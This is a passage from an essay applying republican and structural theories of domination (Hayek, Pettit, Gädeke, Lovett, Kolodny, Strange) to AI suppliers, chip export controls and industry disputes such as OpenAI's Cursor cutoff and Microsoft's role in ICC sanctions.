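Other libertarians disagreed. An article in Mises Daily objects that the owner is only refusing an exchange. Ronald Hamowy, in *Hamowy's Critique of Hayek's Concept of Freedom*, argued that Hayek's test would make ordinary bargains coercive. He imagines a host who will invite a guest only if the guest agrees to wash the silver and china. If the guest cares enough about his social position, the contract seems coercive by Hayek's test, even though both sides agreed to it freely.

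Hayek (1981), in *Hayek's Response to Hamowy's Critique*, answered that coercion must leave its victim worse off than he would have been without the coercer's action. An offer only adds an option, however high the price. By this test the host does not coerce, but the owner of the spring does not seem to either, since without him the settlers would have no water. Hayek admitted that the distinction was hard to state. He suggested that people are entitled to count on water in such a place, as they are on an urgent operation that only one doctor can perform. Refusing either except on unusual terms is then a harmful change in their situation.

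Like Nozick, Hayek needs a moral baseline, because he can't say that the owner coerces the settlers until he has said what the owner owes them. He could have taken another reason from the original story, in which the settlers moved there because they were relying on the water. A hospital that let its clerks go because the software was cheap and dependable has relied on its supplier in a similar way. The comparison isn't exact, because the settlers would die of thirst, whereas a hospital group worth 40 without AI would stay in business, though some of its emergency patients might die.

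Hayek conceded less than a republican would want. If the owner sells water cheaply to everyone, Hayek has no complaint, but Pettit would say the owner still dominates all the settlers. Hayek wanted to make such monopolists treat all customers alike. This would prevent the owner from singling anyone out, which reduces arbitrariness in Lovett's sense, but it would give the settlers no say over the price.

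The spring also raises a difficulty for Pettit. He defines domination as the ability to interfere, and it isn't obvious that refusing to help someone is interference. Tom O'Shea makes this point about medical care, where a patient who cannot walk may be at the mercy of people who decline to drive her. Much of an AI supplier's power comes from being able to withhold something useful. Pettit's theory therefore applies to AI only if withdrawing a service that people have come to rely on counts as interference, and it seems reasonable to say that it does.

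### Does domination need a master?

Suppose that five suppliers compete for the hospital's business and all of them insist on the thirty-day clause. The group can easily leave any one of them, but it can't do without all five. American labour reformers made a similar complaint about work in the nineteenth century. One of their journals wrote in 1886 that because a few people owned the land and tools, the worker could not produce "without giving himself a boss, or master". He could choose which master to work for. Alex Gourevitch calls this structural domination.

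Pettit and Lovett reply that only agents dominate. Laws and customs may put a husband or an employer in a position to dominate, but someone who has not yet taken a job faces only the risk of domination.

Gädeke gives structures a larger role. Her example is a mugger who points a gun at someone in a park, which Pettit counts as domination. If the ability to shoot is enough for domination, the mugger dominates everyone he has noticed, including a sunbather who hasn't seen him. If he dominates only the person at gunpoint, domination is no different from interference. Gädeke therefore distinguishes an opportunistic ability, which disappears when someone turns up to stop the mugger, from a robust one that social norms and institutions support. In a society that tolerates the mugging of women, he dominates the women in the park but not the men, even though he could shoot either.

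Gädeke's distinction fits the hospital case. A criminal gang that breaks into the triage system and demands a ransom might do as much damage as the supplier could. But the police would pursue the gang, whereas the courts would uphold the supplier's right to end the service. On her account, the supplier may therefore dominate the hospital, while the gang only threatens it.

Gädeke also describes systemic domination, which needs no particular dominator. Even if a woman in a sexist society lived and worked only with other women, she would still see advertisements and films that treat women as objects, and she would have no say in the norms behind them. The many people who sustain those norms do not individually dominate her, but Gädeke does not think the system has any power apart from them.

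Marxist writers put more weight on markets. Søren Mau's *Mute Compulsion* (2023) takes its title from Marx's phrase for what keeps workers in their place with little need for violence. Mau contrasts violence and ideology, which act on people directly, with economic power, which acts on their surroundings. Someone without land or tools has to sell his labour to live, even if nobody threatens him or persuades him that this is fair. Competition puts pressure on employers too, because a firm with higher costs than its rivals may go bankrupt. Mau thinks force is still necessary, since the state has to protect property.

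William Clare Roberts reads Marx as holding that market forces themselves dominate people, much as a master does. Nicholas Vrousalis, in *Domination as Disempowering Power*, looks for a principled way to distinguish the power of parents and doctors from that of robbers and pimps. In his work on capitalism, he gives structures an important role but still argues that capitalists dominate workers, with the help of others such as the courts that uphold their ownership.

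If one of the five suppliers could drop the thirty-day clause and stay in business, the clause is its own choice, and the hospital has a complaint against it. If insurers or investors would ruin any supplier that dropped the clause, the suppliers are partly trapped as well, and the hospital's complaint lies mainly with whoever could change the rule for everyone, probably a legislature. Guzzini would call the suppliers' situation governance. Since domination here means subjection to *another's* uncontrolled power, it seems better to keep the word for cases with an identifiable holder of power. But the Marxists and labour reformers are right that being able to switch suppliers doesn't help much when all of them impose the same terms.

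### Could any crowd be a master?

If unused power is enough for domination, everyone may be dominated all the time. Keith Dowding points out that for any person, some group of other people could together stop him from doing what he wants. Republicans can't treat domination as an injustice if it is an unavoidable part of living among other people.

Pettit and Christian List argued that a group dominates only if it is organised to act as one agent. A class of students who all dislike their professor is not such a group until they agree to drive him off campus after the next surprise quiz.

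Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, turned this answer against Pettit. To avoid domination by their government, the people must have the power to resist it. They have this power even when unorganised, because crowds can gather quickly when a government does something outrageous. But a people strong enough to resist a government could also crush any individual. Ingham and Lovett (2019) state the dilemma in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*: if possible coordination is enough to give the people control of officials, then countless possible groups dominate everyone.

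Lovett later answers that only "latent teams" count, meaning people who have already solved the problem of acting together or are about to. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a student gains 1 if the class drives the professor out and loses 10 if she stands up and nobody follows. If p is the probability that enough others join her, standing up is worth p − 10(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 10/11, or about 91%. In an ordinary classroom, p is far lower. By contrast, when a homeless man walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet, any diner who objects can count on the staff and the other diners for support, so the man has good reason to feel at their mercy.

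This deals with Dowding's problem fairly well. Five suppliers do not dominate a hospital just because they could in theory all refuse it, but they might if they shared a blacklist. It also weakens Simpson's argument, because people may expect others to join them against a coup but not against a neighbour. This is not guaranteed, though, because where most people despise a minority, they may already be a latent team against it. Republicans should say that the majority dominates the minority in that case, and admit that a people able to control its government can still be dangerous to some of its members.

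In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Kolodny objects that republicans count too many people as dominators, because they count people merely for what they could do. He imagines a gentle giant who could overpower a whole village but doesn't want to, and so has moved to a nearby hill. Republicans have to say that the giant dominates the villagers. Kolodny thinks the real complaint is about being another person's inferior, and that the giant makes nobody inferior.

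Icardi replies that Gädeke's version of the theory mostly escapes this objection, because it counts power as domination only when a structure supports it. This reply works for chance encounters like the mugger's, but not for the supplier, because contract law supports the supplier's position.

Kolodny's own account fits the supplier less easily. He is concerned with relations between natural persons, so a hospital group can't be a company's inferior, although an administrator who has to humour the company's executives might be inferior to them. He also regards power as less objectionable when it is confined to one setting, as a flight attendant's is. On this view, a supplier's power would be less objectionable if the supplier controlled only triage than if it also ran the hospital's billing, staffing and patient records.

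### What if both sides gain?

A defender of the supplier could say that this kind of dependence wrongs nobody. The hospital group signed its contract willingly, and on the invented numbers it is 60 a year better off than it would be without AI. Pettit himself thinks offers don't dominate, because they add options and people can refuse them.

But some deals that benefit both sides still seem wrong. Icardi describes an employer who offers an unemployed person a job with very low pay and terrible conditions. In a 2013 article, Vrousalis imagined someone who finds a stranger in a pit and will pull him out only if he signs a sweatshop contract. Both are better off if the stranger signs. The case shows that mutual benefit isn't enough to make a deal acceptable. But the deal may be wrong only because people have a duty to rescue a stranger from a pit, and a company has no similar duty to build triage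 software.

A better reply is that the benefit doesn't require uncontrolled power. The neighbouring hospital gets the same benefit from a supplier that has to answer to a judge.

The objection would be stronger if the first hospital had accepted the thirty-day clause in return for a discount of, say, 3 a year, because it would then have sold some of its security, as people often do. Even so, the group agreed to the clause when it had a rival to turn to, and the clause still applies after the rival has closed. The patients waiting in the queue also never agreed to the clause.

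Dependence alone does not wrong anyone. A patient under anaesthetic depends completely on her surgeon, but the surgeon has to answer to the hospital, a licensing body and the courts. It is harder to say whether a considerate supplier without such checks is already wronging anyone. Gädeke treats domination as a position someone occupies rather than something they do, so a hospital that depends on such a supplier can object to the arrangement from the start, even if nobody has yet behaved badly. The supplier becomes easier to blame once it exploits its position or resists being held accountable.

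### AI developers and the people they affect

Jonne Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, applies republican theory to AI systems in health care and other important parts of society. Maas distinguishes the "shapers", who develop and deploy a system, from the "affected", who use it or are subject to its results. She gives three reasons why shapers dominate the affected. They make decisions that others have to live with. Their systems are often so opaque that it is hard to hold anyone to account. And existing social structures strengthen the shapers and make it harder for others to challenge them.

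The hospital group is a shaper in relation to patients because it deploys the triage model, but it is also subject to its supplier's decisions. Emerson observed that the same person often dominates one party and is subservient to another. Fixing the group's contract would therefore do little for patients unless the group also had to answer to them.

A patient can hardly contest a ranking that nobody can explain, so opacity matters even though it does not give anyone power by itself. But an explanation would not be enough, since a patient who learns why the software put her last may still have nobody to appeal to. Maas argues similarly against relying on more explainable systems or on naive, voluntary consultation with the people affected. She proposes to "design for non-domination", which means looking at the law and the economy around a system as well as the software. She also discusses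 other ways of owning AI.

Maas's account needs some measure of dependence. A photo-editing app also has shapers and affected people, but a user who dislikes it can delete it, so it would be an exaggeration to say that the developer dominates her. Maas avoids most such cases by concentrating on important services. Adding Lovett's condition of dependence would exclude the rest and show where the complaint of domination is strongest. A patient in the triage queue, for example, can't see the supplier's contract or change the setting that ranks her, and in an emergency she can't go to another hospital.

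## What markets and infrastructure do AI leaders control, and how have they used that control?

The company that supplies the hospital's triage model probably rents computing from a cloud company, which fills its data centres with chips that Nvidia designs in California. TSMC makes those chips in Taiwan, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands. If ASML stopped servicing its machines, the effects would eventually reach the hospital, though probably nobody at ASML has heard of it. A company's place in this chain gives it power only if others can't easily do without it, so its market share is only part of the evidence.

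### Chips, data centres and money

In Strange's production structure, the companies that are hardest to replace are near the start of the AI supply chain. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of contract chipmaking revenue at about 70% in the second quarter of 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia's chips supplied over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, with Google's and Amazon's own chips supplying much of the rest. Fortune reported that Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter to 26 July 2026, including $89 billion from data centres.

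Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together held 65% of the cloud market in 2024, also develop AI models, so they compete with some of their cloud customers. SpaceX has been in the same position since it absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for data centre capacity.

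Finance matters when sums are this large, because a small company with a better idea for training a model still needs somebody to pay for the chips, and few investors can. In August 2026, SpaceX spent $60 billion on a single acquisition, the popular programming tool Cursor.

Holdings in the security structure are harder to count. They include models that can find weaknesses in other people's software, and computing power that governments can draw on in a crisis. In Epoch AI's 2025 data on large AI computing clusters, the United States had about 75% of the capacity and China had 15%. The data covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world total, so the exact split is uncertain.

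*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) uses Strange's theory to connect these holdings. Finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure limits what AI systems can do, and those systems may or may not make anyone more productive. Herrera doesn't test the framework but gives a helpful standard for infrastructure. Something qualifies if other people organise their work around it, need access to it to take part, and can't replace it without serious disruption. ASML's machines easily meet this standard, while a chatbot that drafts someone's emails does not.

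All of these companies also depend on governments. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists ways states and AI companies strengthen or weaken each other. A state can subsidise a company, protect it from competition law, restrict its chips or refuse it electricity. Refusing electricity is a serious threat because the International Energy Agency expects the world's data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, more than double their use at the time of the forecast. A company can threaten to move elsewhere, which probably works better against a small country than a large one. The paper concentrates on great powers and does not measure how often any of these methods succeeds.

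### How long does a lead last?

The leading AI model changes much more often than the leading chipmaker. Epoch AI has found that models usually lead its capability index only briefly, and it treats the long lead of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, as unusual. It also estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't switch it off remotely.

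This lag can greatly reduce a supplier's power. In the earlier invented example, the hospital group was worth 100 a year with its supplier and 40 without AI, so once the only rival closed, the supplier could take up to 60. If the group can run an open-weight model that makes it worth 85, the supplier can take at most 15. The group would still need chips and staff to run the model, and time to test it.

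Customers may rarely change suppliers even when the best model changes often. If the best model changed every three months, it would change eight times during the two years the hospital needs to leave its supplier. Competition between model companies also doesn't create competition between makers of chip tools, so five model companies may compete for every customer while all of them depend on ASML.

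Most American firms are not yet in the hospital's position. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that 22% of firms told the Census Bureau they used AI, up from 18% on the same question eight months earlier. The figure counts a small shop and a large bank equally, and it can miss a firm whose accountant or payment company relies on AI. Still, if about four in five firms say they don't use AI, it is hard to argue that AI suppliers already have power over most of the economy.

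### An index without scores

In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose a way to track such changes. They start with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. For each pair, they would record the resources one side has, how it uses them, which of the other side's actions it can affect and by how much, and what each side loses in the process. They have not yet produced any scores, and they recommend that experts from all four groups settle the details through repeated rounds of anonymous questionnaires.

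The hospital's supplier illustrates the scheme. Its resource is the triage model, which it uses by refusing to renew the contract unless the hospital hands over patient records. The effect is how much this threat raises the probability that the hospital hands them over, which is Dahl's subtraction again. For the hospital's costs, Kim and colleagues refer in one place to the cost of complying and in another to the cost of refusing. The index needs both, because in the earlier example the closure of the rival supplier made the hospital give in by making refusal more expensive, while complying cost the same as before.

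Kim and colleagues sensibly doubt that a single number could express a company's total power. But they limit the index to "power over" that someone exercises, and their definition requires the effect to match what the powerful party wants. These limits exclude much of what Strange cared about, including the harm a central bank unintentionally does abroad.

They also expect the largest disparities to favour the technology sector, citing falling hardware costs, growing private investment and the wide availability of capable models. Investment may well have that effect, but cheaper hardware and widely available models could do the opposite by making a hospital less dependent on any particular supplier.

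### Chokepoints and surveillance

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how a state can exploit this kind of dependence. They argue that networks tend to grow unevenly, whereas many earlier scholars had expected trade and communication to make countries depend on each other more or less equally. New members connect to the hub with the most connections, and after some years most traffic passes through a few places.

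A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could see every inmate. It can also shut someone out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main example of both is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries international payment instructions between banks. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under American pressure and European law, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which then had great difficulty getting paid for oil.

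To control a hub on its territory, a state needs laws that let it give the hub orders and officials who can use those laws. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States had both for finance, but that for the internet it had mainly the means of surveillance. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) draws on their work to argue that the United States preferred to leave the internet in private hands and exploit it rather than join other states in regulating it.

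Both effects could apply to AI. A company that runs a model through an API can often see what customers ask it, so it might learn of an outbreak from a hospital's requests before the hospital announces one. The company can also stop answering those requests. Farrell and Newman wrote about states, but a company can close its own API without a government's help. The government matters when it can order the company to close the API or forbid it from doing so.

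Strange wanted to know who sets the conditions under which everyone acts, including conditions that nobody uses as a weapon. Farrell and Newman instead study what happens when a state picks a target, so they are mostly concerned with how structural power becomes coercion.

### American controls on AI chips

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips, and many of the tools for making them, to China. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so they bind TSMC. Washington has changed the terms repeatedly. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy earlier limits, and that summer it agreed to allow the sales in return for 15% of the revenue.

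By August 2026 Nvidia's sales to Chinese data centres were near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. American rules were partly responsible, but Chinese regulators had also told companies in 2025 to stop buying some of the chips that the US still allowed. Chinese companies were meanwhile legally renting computing power from data centres abroad.

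On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted this practice. Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* describes a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and another for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing to companies based in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, rates roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the limit. The largest AI data centres have well over 100,000 such chips. A Chinese company could still rent enough to run a modest service, but not enough to train a frontier model nearly as fast as its American rivals can.

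The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* reports that Beijing called the rule economic coercion. Most of the controls on China are better described as denial, because coercion requires a demand and the 2022 rules named nothing that China could do to have them lifted. The United States was refusing to let its companies deal with a rival, and threatening them with penalties if they disobeyed.

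The controls become a bargaining tool when a president offers to relax them. The November rule came out as Donald Trump was travelling to meet Xi Jinping, and he had threatened or imposed technology restrictions before earlier meetings. If he offers chips in return for a trade concession, how to describe the exchange depends on the baseline. It is an offer when judged against the present ban, but China had open trade in 2021, so he would also be asking it to make a concession to regain something it used to have.

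The rule is much closer to plain coercion when applied to data centres in Southeast Asia. According to HeadTopics' *US tightens AI chip export rules*, those already serving Chinese firms have 90 days from the date it takes effect to get a licence, or they may face export restrictions themselves. The demand is clear, the consequence is serious, and there is little doubt about the baseline, because the data centres had been renting out their machines legally. They could drop their Chinese customers or look for chips that American rules don't cover, which would probably be worse and scarcer.

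The governments of Singapore and Malaysia put up little resistance to tighter US controls on AI chip exports. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country doesn't enforce other countries' export controls but would help American officials carry out checks. Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, told its operators to comply. Singapore made up 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales in 2025, but only 1% of the chips stayed there for use, so it has less to lose than Nvidia's accounts suggest.

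The rule is also an example of structural power in Strange's sense. American companies may ship chips to the five countries without a licence if they report what they send. A Malaysian data centre now has to wait for officials in Washington to review its order, while Microsoft can build nearby without that review. Microsoft has threatened nobody, and by Guzzini's argument, benefiting from the rule doesn't mean that Microsoft holds the power. The American government wrote the exemption and could remove it.

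China has some power of its own, since it and the United States each control goods the other cannot quickly replace. In October 2025, China announced much wider controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and some chipmaking equipment. It suspended most of the new rules weeks later, when Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in which the United States also postponed some restrictions.

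The Commerce Department can block or allow chip exports without asking Congress. Several bills would change this or tighten the controls. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review changes to the rules, and the Match Act would put pressure on allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling and servicing chipmaking tools for China. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, gives at least a couple of these measures up to a 65% chance of passing. Review by Congress would make the Commerce Department's power less arbitrary for Americans, but people running a data centre in Malaysia would still have no vote.

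### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor, a tool for writing code with AI, offered models from several companies. OpenAI had supplied it for nearly four years when SpaceX finished buying Cursor in mid-August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI proposed in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* to end the supply on 12 November, and said that Cursor would get none of its future models.

OpenAI said it was cancelling because it couldn't trust Musk's companies to respect its terms. It alleged that Twitter had broken a contract after Musk bought it, and cited Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after a change of owner, and OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed.

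Cursor and its users had fairly good alternatives. OpenAI controlled only its own models, so Cursor could have carried on with other companies' models. Programmers could also have paid OpenAI directly and entered their own access key in Cursor, although Popular AI (2026) warned in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* that several of the tool's most convenient features would not work that way. Windsurf, another coding tool, had a harder time in June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy it. Windsurf complained that Anthropic had cut most of Windsurf's direct supply of Claude models with less than five days' notice.

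The evidence from August suggests that OpenAI was refusing to deal. It made no public demand that SpaceX could meet to keep the models, and it was using a right that Cursor had accepted in the contract. Frankfurt's test supports the same conclusion, because Cursor could get comparable models elsewhere.

Later events make this less certain. On 12 November OpenAI extended the supply without setting a new end date, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the tool Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that SpaceX gets the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model. In return, OpenAI gets stronger protections over how others use its models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

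If OpenAI was always willing to keep supplying Cursor on better terms, the August notice looks more like a threat, though a lawful one. If it meant to stop supplying Cursor and later changed its mind, the notice was a refusal that happened to improve its bargaining position. Nozick's distinction between threats and warnings depends on such intentions, and OpenAI has not explained the reversal.

According to Clubic, TechCrunch guessed that both companies had something to lose. OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public, and SpaceX had just paid $60 billion for a product that many people used with OpenAI's models. SpaceX may also have hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI. If these guesses are right, the companies depended on each other enough that neither could dictate terms. The programmers had less say, and might have had to change how they worked because of a dispute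 over a contract they had never seen.

### Who may use the strongest hacking tools?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave access only to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI did something similar in September with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the cyber risk level it calls Critical. The version on general sale refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities.

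Each company controlled access to its own model but made no demands of most outsiders. A hospital that could not use Mythos could still buy ordinary security software, and it would benefit whenever Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows. This is an ordinary refusal to deal, and the companies had a good reason for it, since unrestricted access could help people break into computer systems.

The choice of who gets access still matters to everyone else. Suppose an open-weight model with the same hacking ability appears three months later. The selected companies will have had three months to search their own code, but a small firm that wrote a hospital's appointment system will have had none, and attackers may find its mistakes before it does. The hospital is in more danger than before, though neither AI company has taken anything from it. By deciding who could prepare, the companies affected who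 was safe, which is the kind of power Strange placed in the security structure.

Hayek's spring in the oasis is a useful comparison. As long as Anthropic selects organisations by how many people rely on their software, an excluded firm has no stronger complaint than a patient with a minor injury who has to wait. But if Anthropic threatened to cut off a bank for buying other services from a rival, that would be coercion on almost any baseline, because the bank would already be using the model to protect its customers. Nothing suggests that either company has done this. Still, an applicant rejected for a bad reason needs someone to appeal to, and letting the company review its own decision is a poor safeguard.

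If a government made the decision, there would be a public authority to hold responsible. That government could also choose whose software gets repaired first, and foreign hospitals might have more reason to worry about its choices than about Anthropic's.

### Microsoft and the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court tries people for war crimes and other grave offences. In November 2024 it issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Trump responded in February 2025 with an order that allowed sanctions against the court's staff, and his administration applied them to its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Anyone under American jurisdiction who gave Khan services, including technology services, risked a fine or prison.

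In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Many Europeans concluded that an American company had cut off services to an international court on Washington's orders. Microsoft denied this, saying it had never stopped or suspended services to the court and had been in contact with it throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official.

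Both versions can be true, because one is about the prosecutor's email account and the other is about the court's. Microsoft's version corrects the more dramatic story, since the court's other staff kept their email. But it is still worrying that the prosecutor lost a tool he used for work because of a government's decision about the cases he was pursuing, and that he had to rely on a company that could not ignore that government.

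The American government was coercing the International Criminal Court, imposing penalties to make it stop pursuing Americans and their allies. It was also threatening to punish Microsoft and every other American supplier for serving Karim Khan, the court's prosecutor. Microsoft made no demand of its own and, as far as the public record shows, only refused to deal, under legal pressure. The structural power lay in the fact that a court in the Netherlands ran on software from a company subject to American law.

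Khan could replace his email quickly, but switching was harder for the court because its documents, calendars and archives were tied to the same supplier. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would move its staff to openDesk, a set of office programs that a German state-owned company assembles from open-source software.

Microsoft may have had more freedom than the sanctions suggest. In June 2025 the administration sanctioned four of the court's judges, and Microsoft told the New York Times that it had not suspended their email and had by then changed its policies to protect customers in such situations. Microsoft therefore treated similar people differently within months under the same presidential order. By Guzzini's test, this is evidence that Microsoft had some power over the result in Khan's case, though the lawyers who advised it in the spring might reply that nobody could yet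 tell how strictly the government would enforce the order.

### When a position becomes a threat

Cursor had used OpenAI's models and the court had used Microsoft's software for years before either had much reason to think about it. The technology stayed the same, but the relationships changed when a rival bought Cursor and a government decided to punish a prosecutor. A customer's exposure therefore depends on who might come to own or command its supplier, as well as on how the supplier behaves now.

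A supplier or state that holds such a position starts to coerce when it attaches a condition that the other party can meet. Malaysian data centres received a condition and a deadline, while Chinese companies that wanted to buy the best chips were mostly refused. The Malaysian companies can avoid the penalty by complying, which also lets Washington influence how they behave. A flat refusal gives China little reason to do anything except find substitutes.

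Threats also harm the party that makes them. Emerson expected weaker parties to look for alternatives once someone used an advantage against them, and the court's move to openDesk is a small example. In Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia's Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026), a Chinese analyst warns that using export controls as weapons will make American rules less predictable for business. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and has an obvious interest in saying so, but Farrell and Newman similarly warned in 2019 that states might build networks that avoid American hubs. Such networks take years to build, while a threat can work in 90 days, so a government that cares mainly about the next summit may make the threat anyway.

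A threat can sometimes change behaviour without being carried out or even stated. The Chip Security Act, which Congress had not passed by early December 2026, would make chipmakers track where their advanced processors go. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking technology. It also signalled openness to limits on exports to American adversaries, after resisting tighter controls for years. Three congressional committees were about to question Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days before the announcement. Nvidia, the most valuable supplier in the AI industry, may have had its own reasons for wanting to stop smuggling, but it is at least as likely that it was acting in anticipation of the act, much as politicians in Gary had once adjusted to what they expected from U.S. Steel.

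## Can AI leaders set agendas and shape beliefs?

Many people worry less about companies adjusting to politicians, as Nvidia probably did, than about politicians adjusting to what AI companies want and the public coming to believe what the companies' chatbots say. These would be examples of agenda control and the shaping of beliefs, Lukes's second and third dimensions of power.

AI leaders could set agendas and shape beliefs through what the philosopher Seth Lazar calls "automatic authorities" (*Automatic Authorities*, 2024). These are automated systems that people use to exercise power over others, by largely determining what they may know, what they may have and what their options will be. For example, a search engine affects what people know about vaccines. Software that scores loan applications affects what they have, and a leased car that switches itself off after a missed payment affects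 their options.

### Why good results are not enough

Lists of AI ethics principles often focus on whether a system does good or harm, but Lazar thinks good results aren't enough to justify power. In his view, one person's power over another detracts from the freedom of the person subject to it, the equality between them, and their community's ability to run its own affairs. Good results may outweigh these objections but can't fully answer them. He therefore thinks power must be used for a justified purpose, through fair procedures, and by someone with the authority to decide.

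Lazar's best example comes from the Covid pandemic. Phone apps could warn people who had been near an infected person, but to work well they needed a Bluetooth system that Apple and Google had designed. The companies chose a design that protected users' privacy, so the apps could not help officials tracing contacts by hand. Lazar objects that two companies made this choice for everyone, when the health authorities of democratic countries should have made it. He doesn't claim that the choice itself was wrong.

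By the same reasoning, a triage default that saves lives has a good purpose, but its procedure is unfair if patients can't find out why they are waiting or challenge the ranking. The default also lacks authority if nobody responsible for the hospital chose it.

Unelected newspaper editors also decide what thousands of people will know. Lazar can answer that procedure and authority matter most where the stakes are high and someone is making and enforcing rules. But his standard of authority is awkward to apply to beliefs. He would prefer democratic institutions to make the final decisions, but a government that decided what chatbots may say about politics could use that power against its opponents. Having many private chatbot suppliers may be safer, provided people can compare them and switch.

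### Chief executives at the G7

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the G7 leaders for a working lunch at Évian, France. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton 2026) describes this as only the second G7 summit to include a formal session with business leaders, after one with internet executives in 2011. Gautam Mukunda complains in *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* (The Star) that the executives "were treated like peers". The Policy Center for the New South calls them "quasi-diplomatic players".

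An invitation gives executives a chance to influence the agenda, but it doesn't show that they did. Nobody seems to have named an issue that the leaders would have discussed if the executives hadn't kept it out. Two subjects that American companies had reason to avoid did come up. Quartz (2026) listed regulation among the planned topics, and Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, described growing European calls for independence from American technology.

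The order of events also suggests that governments set most of the agenda. The G7 (2026) declaration by digital ministers on 29 May had already covered AI safety and adoption, digital resilience and children's safety online. The strongest known influence on the agenda was the American government's order to Anthropic on 12 June to suspend two of its most advanced models, citing national security. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, reports that Anthropic shut them down worldwide without advance notice, which made dependence on American technology a leading topic of the discussions. At the summit the leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

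The executives may still have affected how the G7 leaders saw the problem. In Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026), the executives warn that companies should not govern such consequential systems alone. Their warning invites regulation, but it also makes them look like indispensable advisers. A researcher with access to the governments' drafts could check whether any proposal disappeared after the executives spoke.

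Mukunda gives a more worrying example from New York, where AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on one Democratic primary for Congress. AI companies and their executives backed different candidates, and the winner had co-sponsored a state AI safety bill that the industry opposed, so the money did not obviously buy the result. But American politicians now know that the industry may spend millions against a candidate it dislikes. U.S. Steel's reputation had a similar effect in Gary, though Crenson could point to a law that came late, whereas Mukunda doesn't name a politician who has dropped a bill.

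### Which risks get counted

Companies have more direct control over their own safety frameworks, which list the dangers they will test for before releasing a model. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and models that act on their own. In 2024, its GPT-4o model scored higher on persuasion than in any other category. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, saying it would handle the problem through other policies, such as limits on using its tools for political campaigning. Here we can identify both the missing issue and the company that removed it.

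It is harder to show that OpenAI kept harmful manipulation off anyone else's agenda. Google DeepMind added the risk to its own framework in September 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI signed, also requires developers to assess it.

A California law from September 2025 is a more plausible example of companies' categories spreading. It requires large developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, so a slow change in what millions of people believe would not qualify. But legislators could have arrived at this definition without copying the companies, since weapons and hacking are obvious dangers.

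### Debaters and canvassers against AI

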